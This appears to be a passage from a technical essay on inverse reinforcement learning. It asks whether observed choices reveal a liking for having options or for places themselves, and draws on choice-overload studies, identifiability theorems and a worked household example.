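This effect resembles the option premium but is stronger. Suppose two targets are each worth 0, the lure is worth −2, and β = 1. One target stands alone and the other shares a menu with the lure. The table shows what each of the four demonstrators ends up with.

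| Demonstrator | Target alone | Target in the pair | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Hard-value | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Noise-aware | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| Choice-averse, κ = 1 | 64% | 32% | 4% |

The soft-optimal demonstrator chooses the pair more often than the single target, but only enough to offset the times they then pick the lure, so they end up with each target equally often. People with firm tastes would also show no difference between the targets on average, because they can get their favourite item whether it is in the pair or alone.

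In the choice-averse family, the odds of ending up with the paired target instead of the solitary one are 2^(−κ) to 1. The lure of choice therefore implies a κ below 0, unless people choose more noisily within the pair than between the pair and the single item. An observer using the standard soft model would still infer that these participants liked something about the pair, because the model's premium for extra options is too small to explain how often they chose it.

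Bown and colleagues also found the effect in a four-door version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a contestant picks a door and may switch after the host opens another. That result is harder to interpret because switching also improves the chance of winning if the host always opens a losing door.

### Shoppers facing large menus

The best-known evidence against the idea that people like having more options comes from Iyengar and Lepper (2000), as described in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010). In an upscale grocery store, 30% of shoppers who saw a tasting table with six jams later bought jam, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. In a laboratory, 48% of people who chose from six chocolates afterwards accepted a box of chocolates instead of money, compared with 12% of those who chose from 30. The people who chose from 30 enjoyed choosing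 more but were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale).

These studies test the soft value only indirectly because they show people a whole menu at once, and all four demonstrators follow the same Boltzmann rule when choosing from a single menu. If all the jams are equally good and leaving the store without jam is one more option, all four should buy more often when there are more jams. If they buy 30% of the time with six jams, the rule predicts that they will buy 63% of the time with 24.

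We can express the results in terms of κ by treating buying as a decision to enter the menu, followed by a choice of jam. The odds of entering a menu of n equally good items are then proportional to n^(1 − κ). The table applies this formula to the original studies, a later jam study in Germany and the average from a meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues. The last two rows give Cohen's d, the difference between groups divided by its standard deviation. A positive d means that people did worse with the larger menu. The calculation for those rows assumes that half the people choose something from the small menu.

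| Study | Menu sizes | People | Result | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original jam study | 6 and 24 | 249 | 30% and 3% bought | 2.9 |
| Original chocolate study | 6 and 30 | 67 | 48% and 12% took chocolates | 2.2 |
| German jam study | 6 and 24 | 504 | d = 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Average of 63 conditions | 7 and 34 | 5,036 | d = 0.02 | 1.0 |

The thesis *The Effect of Having Too Much Choice* reports three replication attempts with 850 participants in total, none of which found an effect. The German jam study was the largest of the three. Across all 50 experiments in the meta-analysis, the 95% confidence interval for d runs from −0.09 to 0.12, which corresponds to a κ between about 0.9 and 1.15.

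Researchers usually take this average as evidence against choice overload, the idea that people suffer from having too many options, but it is also evidence against the option premium. With κ = 0, moving from 7 equally good options to 34 should raise the share of people who choose something from 50% to 83%. Setting κ = 1 predicts an average effect of zero.

The conversion is rough because many of the experiments measured satisfaction instead of purchases. The extra options in a large assortment may also be worse than the first few, in which case the soft model predicts a smaller rise. Scheibehenne and colleagues attribute 68% of the variation in results to differences between studies rather than chance, so the average combines effects that really differ. Published experiments found more overload than unpublished ones, by 0.27 in d.

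One of those differences, whether people have expertise or clear prior preferences, matters for interpreting demonstrations. The effect of having more options was more favorable for people who had either, by 0.50 in d, than for other people. In one experiment with 4 or 16 chocolates, d was −0.36 for people who already had an ideal chocolate in mind and 0.72 for those who didn't. Researchers studying overload often choose exotic products so that participants can't rely on existing preferences. Taxi drivers who know their city are probably more like the people with an ideal chocolate, so the jam result is a poor guide to their κ.

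Later analyses put more weight on circumstances. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants and found a significant overload effect after allowing for moderating variables. They also concluded that satisfaction, regret, putting off the choice and switching to another option are interchangeable measures of overload. McShane and Böckenholt (2017), in *Multilevel Multivariate Meta-analysis with Application to Choice Overload*, instead found that overload varies substantially with the measure, using a method that accounts for dependence between results from the same paper or the same people. If they are right, an observer can't infer from a drop in satisfaction that people would have avoided the menu.

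One experiment found a small effect in the other direction. In *Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025), over 2,248 participants each divided £2.50 between themselves and UK charities. The average donation was £1.59, and offering more charities raised it by about £0.04, or 2.5%. The paper concludes that donors suffer from too little choice rather than too much. But participants didn't choose how many charities they saw, so we can't tell from this result whether they would give anything up for a longer list.

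### When a close choice puts people off

The number of options may matter less than how hard it is to tell which is best. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, tested in seven studies whether people put off a decision when no option has a decisive advantage, and linked such delays to people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Gerasimou (2020), in *The Decision-Conflict Logit*, cites a study in which doctors were willing to prescribe the only drug available for a condition, but some prescribed neither drug when a second was also available.

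This pattern is a problem for the soft model, in which a tie between good options produces the largest premium. Changing κ doesn't help, because at β = 1 the menu {0, 0} is worth 0.57 more than {0, −2} for every value of κ. No model in the family fits someone who chooses readily from {0, −2} but walks away from {0, 0}.

Gerasimou's model gives each option a a positive weight u(a), as in Luce's rule, and gives deferral a weight D that depends on the menu:

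P(defer) = D / (Σ u(a) + D)

D is zero when there is only one option. In one version of the model, it is larger when the options are closer in value. Adding an option makes deferral less likely if it raises the total weight of the options by a larger percentage than it raises D. Suppose two drugs have a weight of 1 each and D = 1, so the doctor defers a third of the time. If a third drug with a weight of 4 raises D to 2, the doctor defers a quarter of the time. The model can therefore explain why people sometimes defer more often when given more options and sometimes less often, depending on whether one option is clearly better than the others.

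The model describes how people respond to a set of options they already have. To predict which way a walker turns at the door, an observer would also have to assume that the walker foresees how hard the next choice will be.

### Deciding whether before deciding which

The effect of a large selection on buying can depend on which decision people make first. In Simonson and Gao's first experiment, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), 149 people saw a small or large selection of jelly beans and could take either beans or a similar amount of cash. The researchers concluded that a large selection encourages people to buy if they first decide whether to buy, but can get in the way if they first decide which product they want.

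The meta-analysis by Scheibehenne and colleagues includes their own experiment with 10 or 50 kinds of jelly bean. In it, 43 people first decided whether to buy, and another 43 first selected a kind. The effect was d = −0.67 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. By the same conversion as before, κ is about 0.1 and 1.3, respectively. With so few people, the ranges are wide (−1.2 to 0.9 and 0.5 to 2.1), and they overlap.

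Deciding whether to buy before deciding what to buy is closer to the walker's choice at the door, which is to pick the square first and a way across it later. If the difference is real, studies that make people compare every option from the start will overestimate the κ relevant to planning. A soft-optimal demonstrator who discounts the future prefers to choose early, so an experiment that also varied when people commit to an option would show whether they value the options themselves or the act of choosing.

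In the original jam study, more shoppers approached the table when it held 24 jams than when it held fewer, but far fewer of them bought any. A bigger display is easier to notice, so the extra visitors may not have been looking for more choice. Still, an observer who recorded only the visits would infer that shoppers liked the larger selection, while one who recorded only the purchases would infer the opposite.

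## Telling a liking for options from a liking for places

Someone who keeps going to the same place may like the place itself, or may like having many options for where to go next. A record of their movements in one fixed layout can't show which, however long it is.

### Why one layout can't settle it

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward. The observer can even choose the soft values in advance. Take any function V, with one number for each state, and set

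r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

With this reward, the value of an action is Q(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) log π(a | s). The sum of exp(βQ(s, a)) over the actions in a state is then exp(βV(s)), because the probabilities add up to 1. The log-sum-exp therefore returns the V that the observer chose, and the Boltzmann rule returns π.

Counting the unknowns makes the result less surprising. Ten states with four actions each give 40 unknown rewards. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state.

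A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a person values options. The soft model also fits someone who chooses every turn by rolling a die. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from the many that fit, and proves how fast estimates approach it. More data bring the estimate closer to the selected reward, which may not be the demonstrator's.

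Similar algebra works for the other demonstrators. Each needs one extra term c(s), which the observer adds to the reward of every action in state s:

| Demonstrator | Extra term c(s) | With n equally probable actions |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 0 | 0 |
| Hard-value | −(1/β) log of the highest probability in s | (log n)/β |
| Noise-aware | H(π)/β | (log n)/β |
| Choice-averse | κ(log n)/β | κ(log n)/β |

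All four models fit the same record perfectly, but they imply different rewards. If a person uses eight exits from a room equally often and β = 1, the hard-value model assigns that room a reward 2.08 higher than the soft model does. Skalse and colleagues prove that the two models leave the same ambiguity in the reward, which can change by potential shaping and by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes.

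Suppose the observer assumes that rewards depend only on where the person is. Cao and colleagues show that choices in even a single layout can contradict this assumption. For example, if three paths across a square all lead straight to the shop, a person with such rewards must use them equally often. But the observer still can't determine κ under this assumption. The choice probabilities show how much the person values each place relative to the others they could have gone to, and that value combines the reward there with the premium or penalty for its exits. The observer can therefore fit the same choices with any κ by adjusting the reward at each place.

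### What a second layout adds

Cao and colleagues next consider two soft-optimal demonstrators who share a reward but have different discount factors or act in different environments. If the two situations differ enough, either no single reward explains both policies, or only one does, up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a computable test for whether the situations differ enough in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With ten states and four actions, the two policies give 40 equations in 20 unknown soft values. The situations pass the test if the matrix of these equations has rank 19, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

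A deadline can also help. Cao and colleagues show that an observer can identify the reward from how behaviour changes as time runs out, if the reward stays the same over time and the observer knows its value at the end. When moves have no random outcomes, and the person can stand still at the start and reach every place within d moves, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough.

There are more equations than unknowns, so the soft model can now fail to fit both policies. If no reward explains both policies, either the demonstrators have different rewards or at least one of them isn't soft-optimal. Hard-value and noise-aware demonstrators will usually fail this test, because their extra terms depend on the choice probabilities, which change with the discount factor or the layout.

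A choice-averse demonstrator can pass this test with any κ, because the penalty κ(log n)/β on a choice among n actions acts like a lower reward. If each state's n stays fixed, so does its penalty, and the soft model explains both policies with the wrong reward. Both papers give every state the same set of actions, so the penalty is the same everywhere, and their theorems recover the reward only up to a constant anyway. To learn κ, the observer needs to see the same place with different numbers of options.

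In the walk to the shop, comparing patient and impatient walkers isn't enough to tell a liking for the square from a liking for the choice of routes across it. Discounting reduces the value of what a walker gains after entering the square but not what they gain on entering it, so the comparison can only separate those two kinds of gain. The pleasure of crossing the square and the premium for having several ways across both come after entering, so discounting reduces both.

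Rolland and colleagues also prove that some rewards cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators. This happens whenever the state includes something that changes independently of what people do, such as the weather. If a walker hates rain equally everywhere, the observer cannot learn this from the walker's routes, because no route affects whether it rains. The observer can still learn whether rain makes the walker prefer the corridor.

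### One item or two

The most direct way to measure κ is to offer a choice between a single item and a menu that adds an equally good second item. Fudenberg and Strzalecki use choices between one-item and two-item menus to prove that κ has only one possible value within their model. Without discounting, the odds of taking the pair are 2^(1 − κ) to 1, so

κ = 1 − log(odds of taking the pair)/log 2

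A person who takes the pair 60% of the time has a κ of 0.42. The formula doesn't contain β, so the observer doesn't need to know how noisy the person is, as long as the person is equally noisy when choosing a menu and when choosing from it. If κ is near 1, a hundred choices give a standard error of about 0.29. Offering eight equally good items instead of two reduces this to 0.10.

Each person's own choices between the two items have to show that the person values them equally. Suppose half of a group always prefers tea and the other half always prefers coffee. The observer lets everyone choose between tea alone and a menu with both. The coffee drinkers always take the menu and the tea drinkers take it half the time, so the group takes it 75% of the time. An observer who treats the group as one person gets a κ of −0.58, although nobody in it values choice for its own sake.

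An observer can also use a second item that is worse than the first. If a person would pick the worse item from the pair 20% of the time, the formula used for the magazine subscription implies that they usually take the pair only if κ is below 0.32. For an equally good item, the threshold is 1. Someone who usually takes the pair when the second item is equally good, but not when it is worse, therefore has a κ between 0.32 and 1. Fudenberg and Strzalecki note that n such comparisons divide the possible values of κ into n + 1 ranges. For each comparison, the observer needs only a clear majority, not a precise percentage.

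Their axioms also include a check on the whole choice-averse family. If the observer offers two menus and then duplicates every item in both, the odds of choosing one menu over the other should stay the same for any κ. Someone who particularly likes menus with exactly one item would fail this check, so no value of κ would describe them.

### Exits that nobody uses

Suppose a room has five exits and a person there takes one of them 1% of the time. Locking that exit changes the log-odds of entering the room by

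log(1 − 0.01) + κ log(5/4)

This is −0.01 at κ = 0, 0.21 at κ = 1 and 0.44 at κ = 2. The change hardly affects a soft-optimal person, while a choice-averse person visits the room more often.

If locking a rarely used exit makes the person visit the room much less often, the person may have foreseen needing the exit, or may dislike losing something. Neither the premium nor choice aversion explains such a large drop, but a foreseen need could. An exit that saves 50 on the one day in a hundred when the person needs it is worth 0.5 a day on average, far more than the 0.01 it adds in the soft model at β = 1. To tell foreseen need from dislike of loss, the observer can compare rooms that have lost an exit with similar rooms that never had it.

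### The central hall

A woman leaves her bedroom each morning and walks to one of four rooms. She can go through the central hall or along a back passage, and both routes take the same time. The hall has eight doors, two to each room, while the passage has a single door, to the kitchen. She takes the hall on eight mornings out of nine and uses each of its doors equally often. The record of each morning ends at the first room she enters.

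With β = 1 and no discounting during the morning, at least four explanations fit this record:

- **She likes the hall.** Being there is worth 2.08 more to her than being in the passage, and the number of doors makes no difference.
- **She doesn't yet know where she will go.** She finds out which room she needs only after choosing her way, and each is equally likely. From the passage, she can reach the other three rooms only through the kitchen, a detour that costs her 2.77. She avoids an expected cost of 2.08 by taking the hall.
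- **She values choice itself.** She is soft-optimal and treats the eight doors as separate options, so the hall has a premium of log 8, or 2.08.
- **The observer has counted doors that she doesn't distinguish.** She values having a choice of four rooms, which gives a premium of 1.39, and she likes the hall by 0.69. An observer who counts eight doors concludes that she doesn't like the hall at all.

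A longer record might already favour uncertainty about where she will go as the explanation, since it would show her walking on from the kitchen after most mornings in the passage. If it doesn't, the observer has to change something, and the table gives the share of mornings on which she would take the hall after each change.

| Change | Likes the hall | Doesn't know where she will go | Values choice itself | Doors miscounted |
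|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| One door to each room locked | 89% | 89% | 80% | 89% |
| A third door to each room added | 89% | 89% | 92% | 89% |
| All hall doors locked except one to the kitchen | 89% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| She learns in advance that she needs the kitchen | 89% | 50% | 89% | 89% |

Locking the spare doors affects her choice only if she treats every door as a separate option. Leaving just one door removes every reason to choose the hall except her liking for it. Learning which room she needs matters only if she was uncertain, because under the other explanations she has nothing to learn. In that case, if she learns that she needs one of the other three rooms, she takes the hall 94% of the time.

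Locking the spare doors, and then locking all the doors but one, separates the four explanations if only one of them holds. No single change separates all four. Distinguishing 89% from 50% by two standard errors takes about ten mornings in each arrangement, and distinguishing 89% from 80% takes about 130.

The observer could instead give the passage eight doors, two to each room. The model predicts the same percentages for this change as for leaving the hall with one door, but here she loses no doors. If the two changes have different effects, she may be reacting to the loss of doors she was used to.

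Suppose she has to use the hall and can pick her door either the evening before or when she reaches the hall, and that the overnight delay reduces the value of the morning by a tenth. If she just likes the hall, she picks early half the time. If she doesn't know which room she will need, she picks early only 13% of the time. If she values choice itself, she picks early 55% of the time, because picking early brings the soft model's premium for choice sooner. That figure is 53% if she distinguishes only the four rooms.

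This is a good test for uncertainty about where she will go, but a poor test of whether she values choice. It takes about 370 nights to distinguish 55% from 50% by two standard errors.

She may like the hall and also value having a choice. Suppose she knows where she will go and treats all eight doors as separate. If her use of the hall falls from 89% to 74% when only one door remains, her log-odds fall from 2.08 to 1.04. The premium therefore accounts for half of the original log-odds, which gives a κ of 0.5, and her liking for the hall accounts for the other half. If she were unsure where she would go, the same fall could come from her wish to avoid detours, so the observer should tell her which room she needs before estimating κ.

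### Fitting κ and changing the layout

An observer who already has a program for the soft model can use it to estimate κ by adding log n to the list of features, where n is the number of options in each state. The weight on log n is then −κ/β. This takes little computation, but the data must include places that differ in their number of exits and are otherwise similar. Without such places, the estimate has the same problem as the one from Borlänge, where unrecorded delays at large junctions could be mistaken for choice aversion. If the observer gives each place its own free reward, κ has no unique value unless the number of exits changes at some place. Rolland and colleagues show that a shorter list of features makes the reward easier to identify, but a short list is also more likely to omit something that varies with the number of exits.

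Changing the layout gives better evidence, and road closures or building work sometimes change it without an experiment. The change has to be large. With 200 mornings in each arrangement, the standard error for κ is about 0.13 when seven of the hall's eight doors are locked, but more than 2 when only one is locked, which is useless for most purposes. More generally, Cao and colleagues explain that when two environments are nearly alike, the equations for the reward are close to having many solutions, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward.

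The observer also has to decide what stays the same after the change. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on where an action leads, data from the old layout may not constrain the expected reward of actions that lead somewhere different in the new one at all. The observer can avoid this problem by assuming that the hall is just as pleasant with one door as with eight, but the hall might be darker or quieter with its doors shut. Habits also take time to change, so choices on the first few mornings may still reflect the old layout.

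An observer could also ask the person directly. Gleave and Toyer point out that comparisons can avoid the ambiguity in demonstrations but demand more mental effort from the user. Skalse and colleagues show that Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between complete courses of action from the start leave some potential shaping undetermined, while comparisons between short fragments determine the reward for every possible move. An observer could ask whether the woman would rather spend a minute in the hall or in the passage, without letting her go anywhere afterward. The result for short fragments assumes unlimited answers, exactly Boltzmann noise, and that she judges only the minute described, but she may still think about where each place leads.

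### Reporting what survives

If none of these is available, the observer can still calculate the reward under several demonstrator models. In a single layout with a separate reward for every action, this takes almost no extra work, because the models' rewards differ only by the terms c(s). The observer can't choose between the models by how well they fit that layout. If the record covers several layouts, the observer can fit each model to some of them and test its predictions on the rest, which is a much stronger test than holding out random trips from the same layouts.

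For the woman in the house, the inferred liking for the hall is κ log 8, as long as the observer has counted the doors correctly and she isn't uncertain about where she will go:

| Assumed κ | Inferred liking for the hall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 2.08 |
| 2 | 4.16 |

The observer can't conclude from the original record that she likes the hall, because that conclusion fails at κ = 0. If she had taken the hall on 19 mornings out of 20, the conclusion would hold for every κ from 0 upward, since eight doors can't account for odds of 19 to 1. The inferred liking would be at least 0.87. More generally, when the continuations are equally good and κ is at least 0, the observer can conclude that something besides their number attracts a person if the odds of entering exceed that number. This check is easy, but some experiments suggest a κ below 0, and in that case even odds of 19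 to 1 might not be enough. The check is also of little use over long horizons, where the accumulated premium can account for almost any odds.

Comparisons between options in the same place are safer, because they come out the same in all four models. If the woman, once in the hall, went to the library twice as often as the kitchen, the library's value would be higher by log 2 in every model. In the choice-averse family, comparisons between two places with the same number of exits don't depend on κ either. An observer could therefore report with some confidence how she values the rooms relative to each other, and give her liking for the hall as a range, from 0 at κ = 0 to 2.08 at κ = 1.
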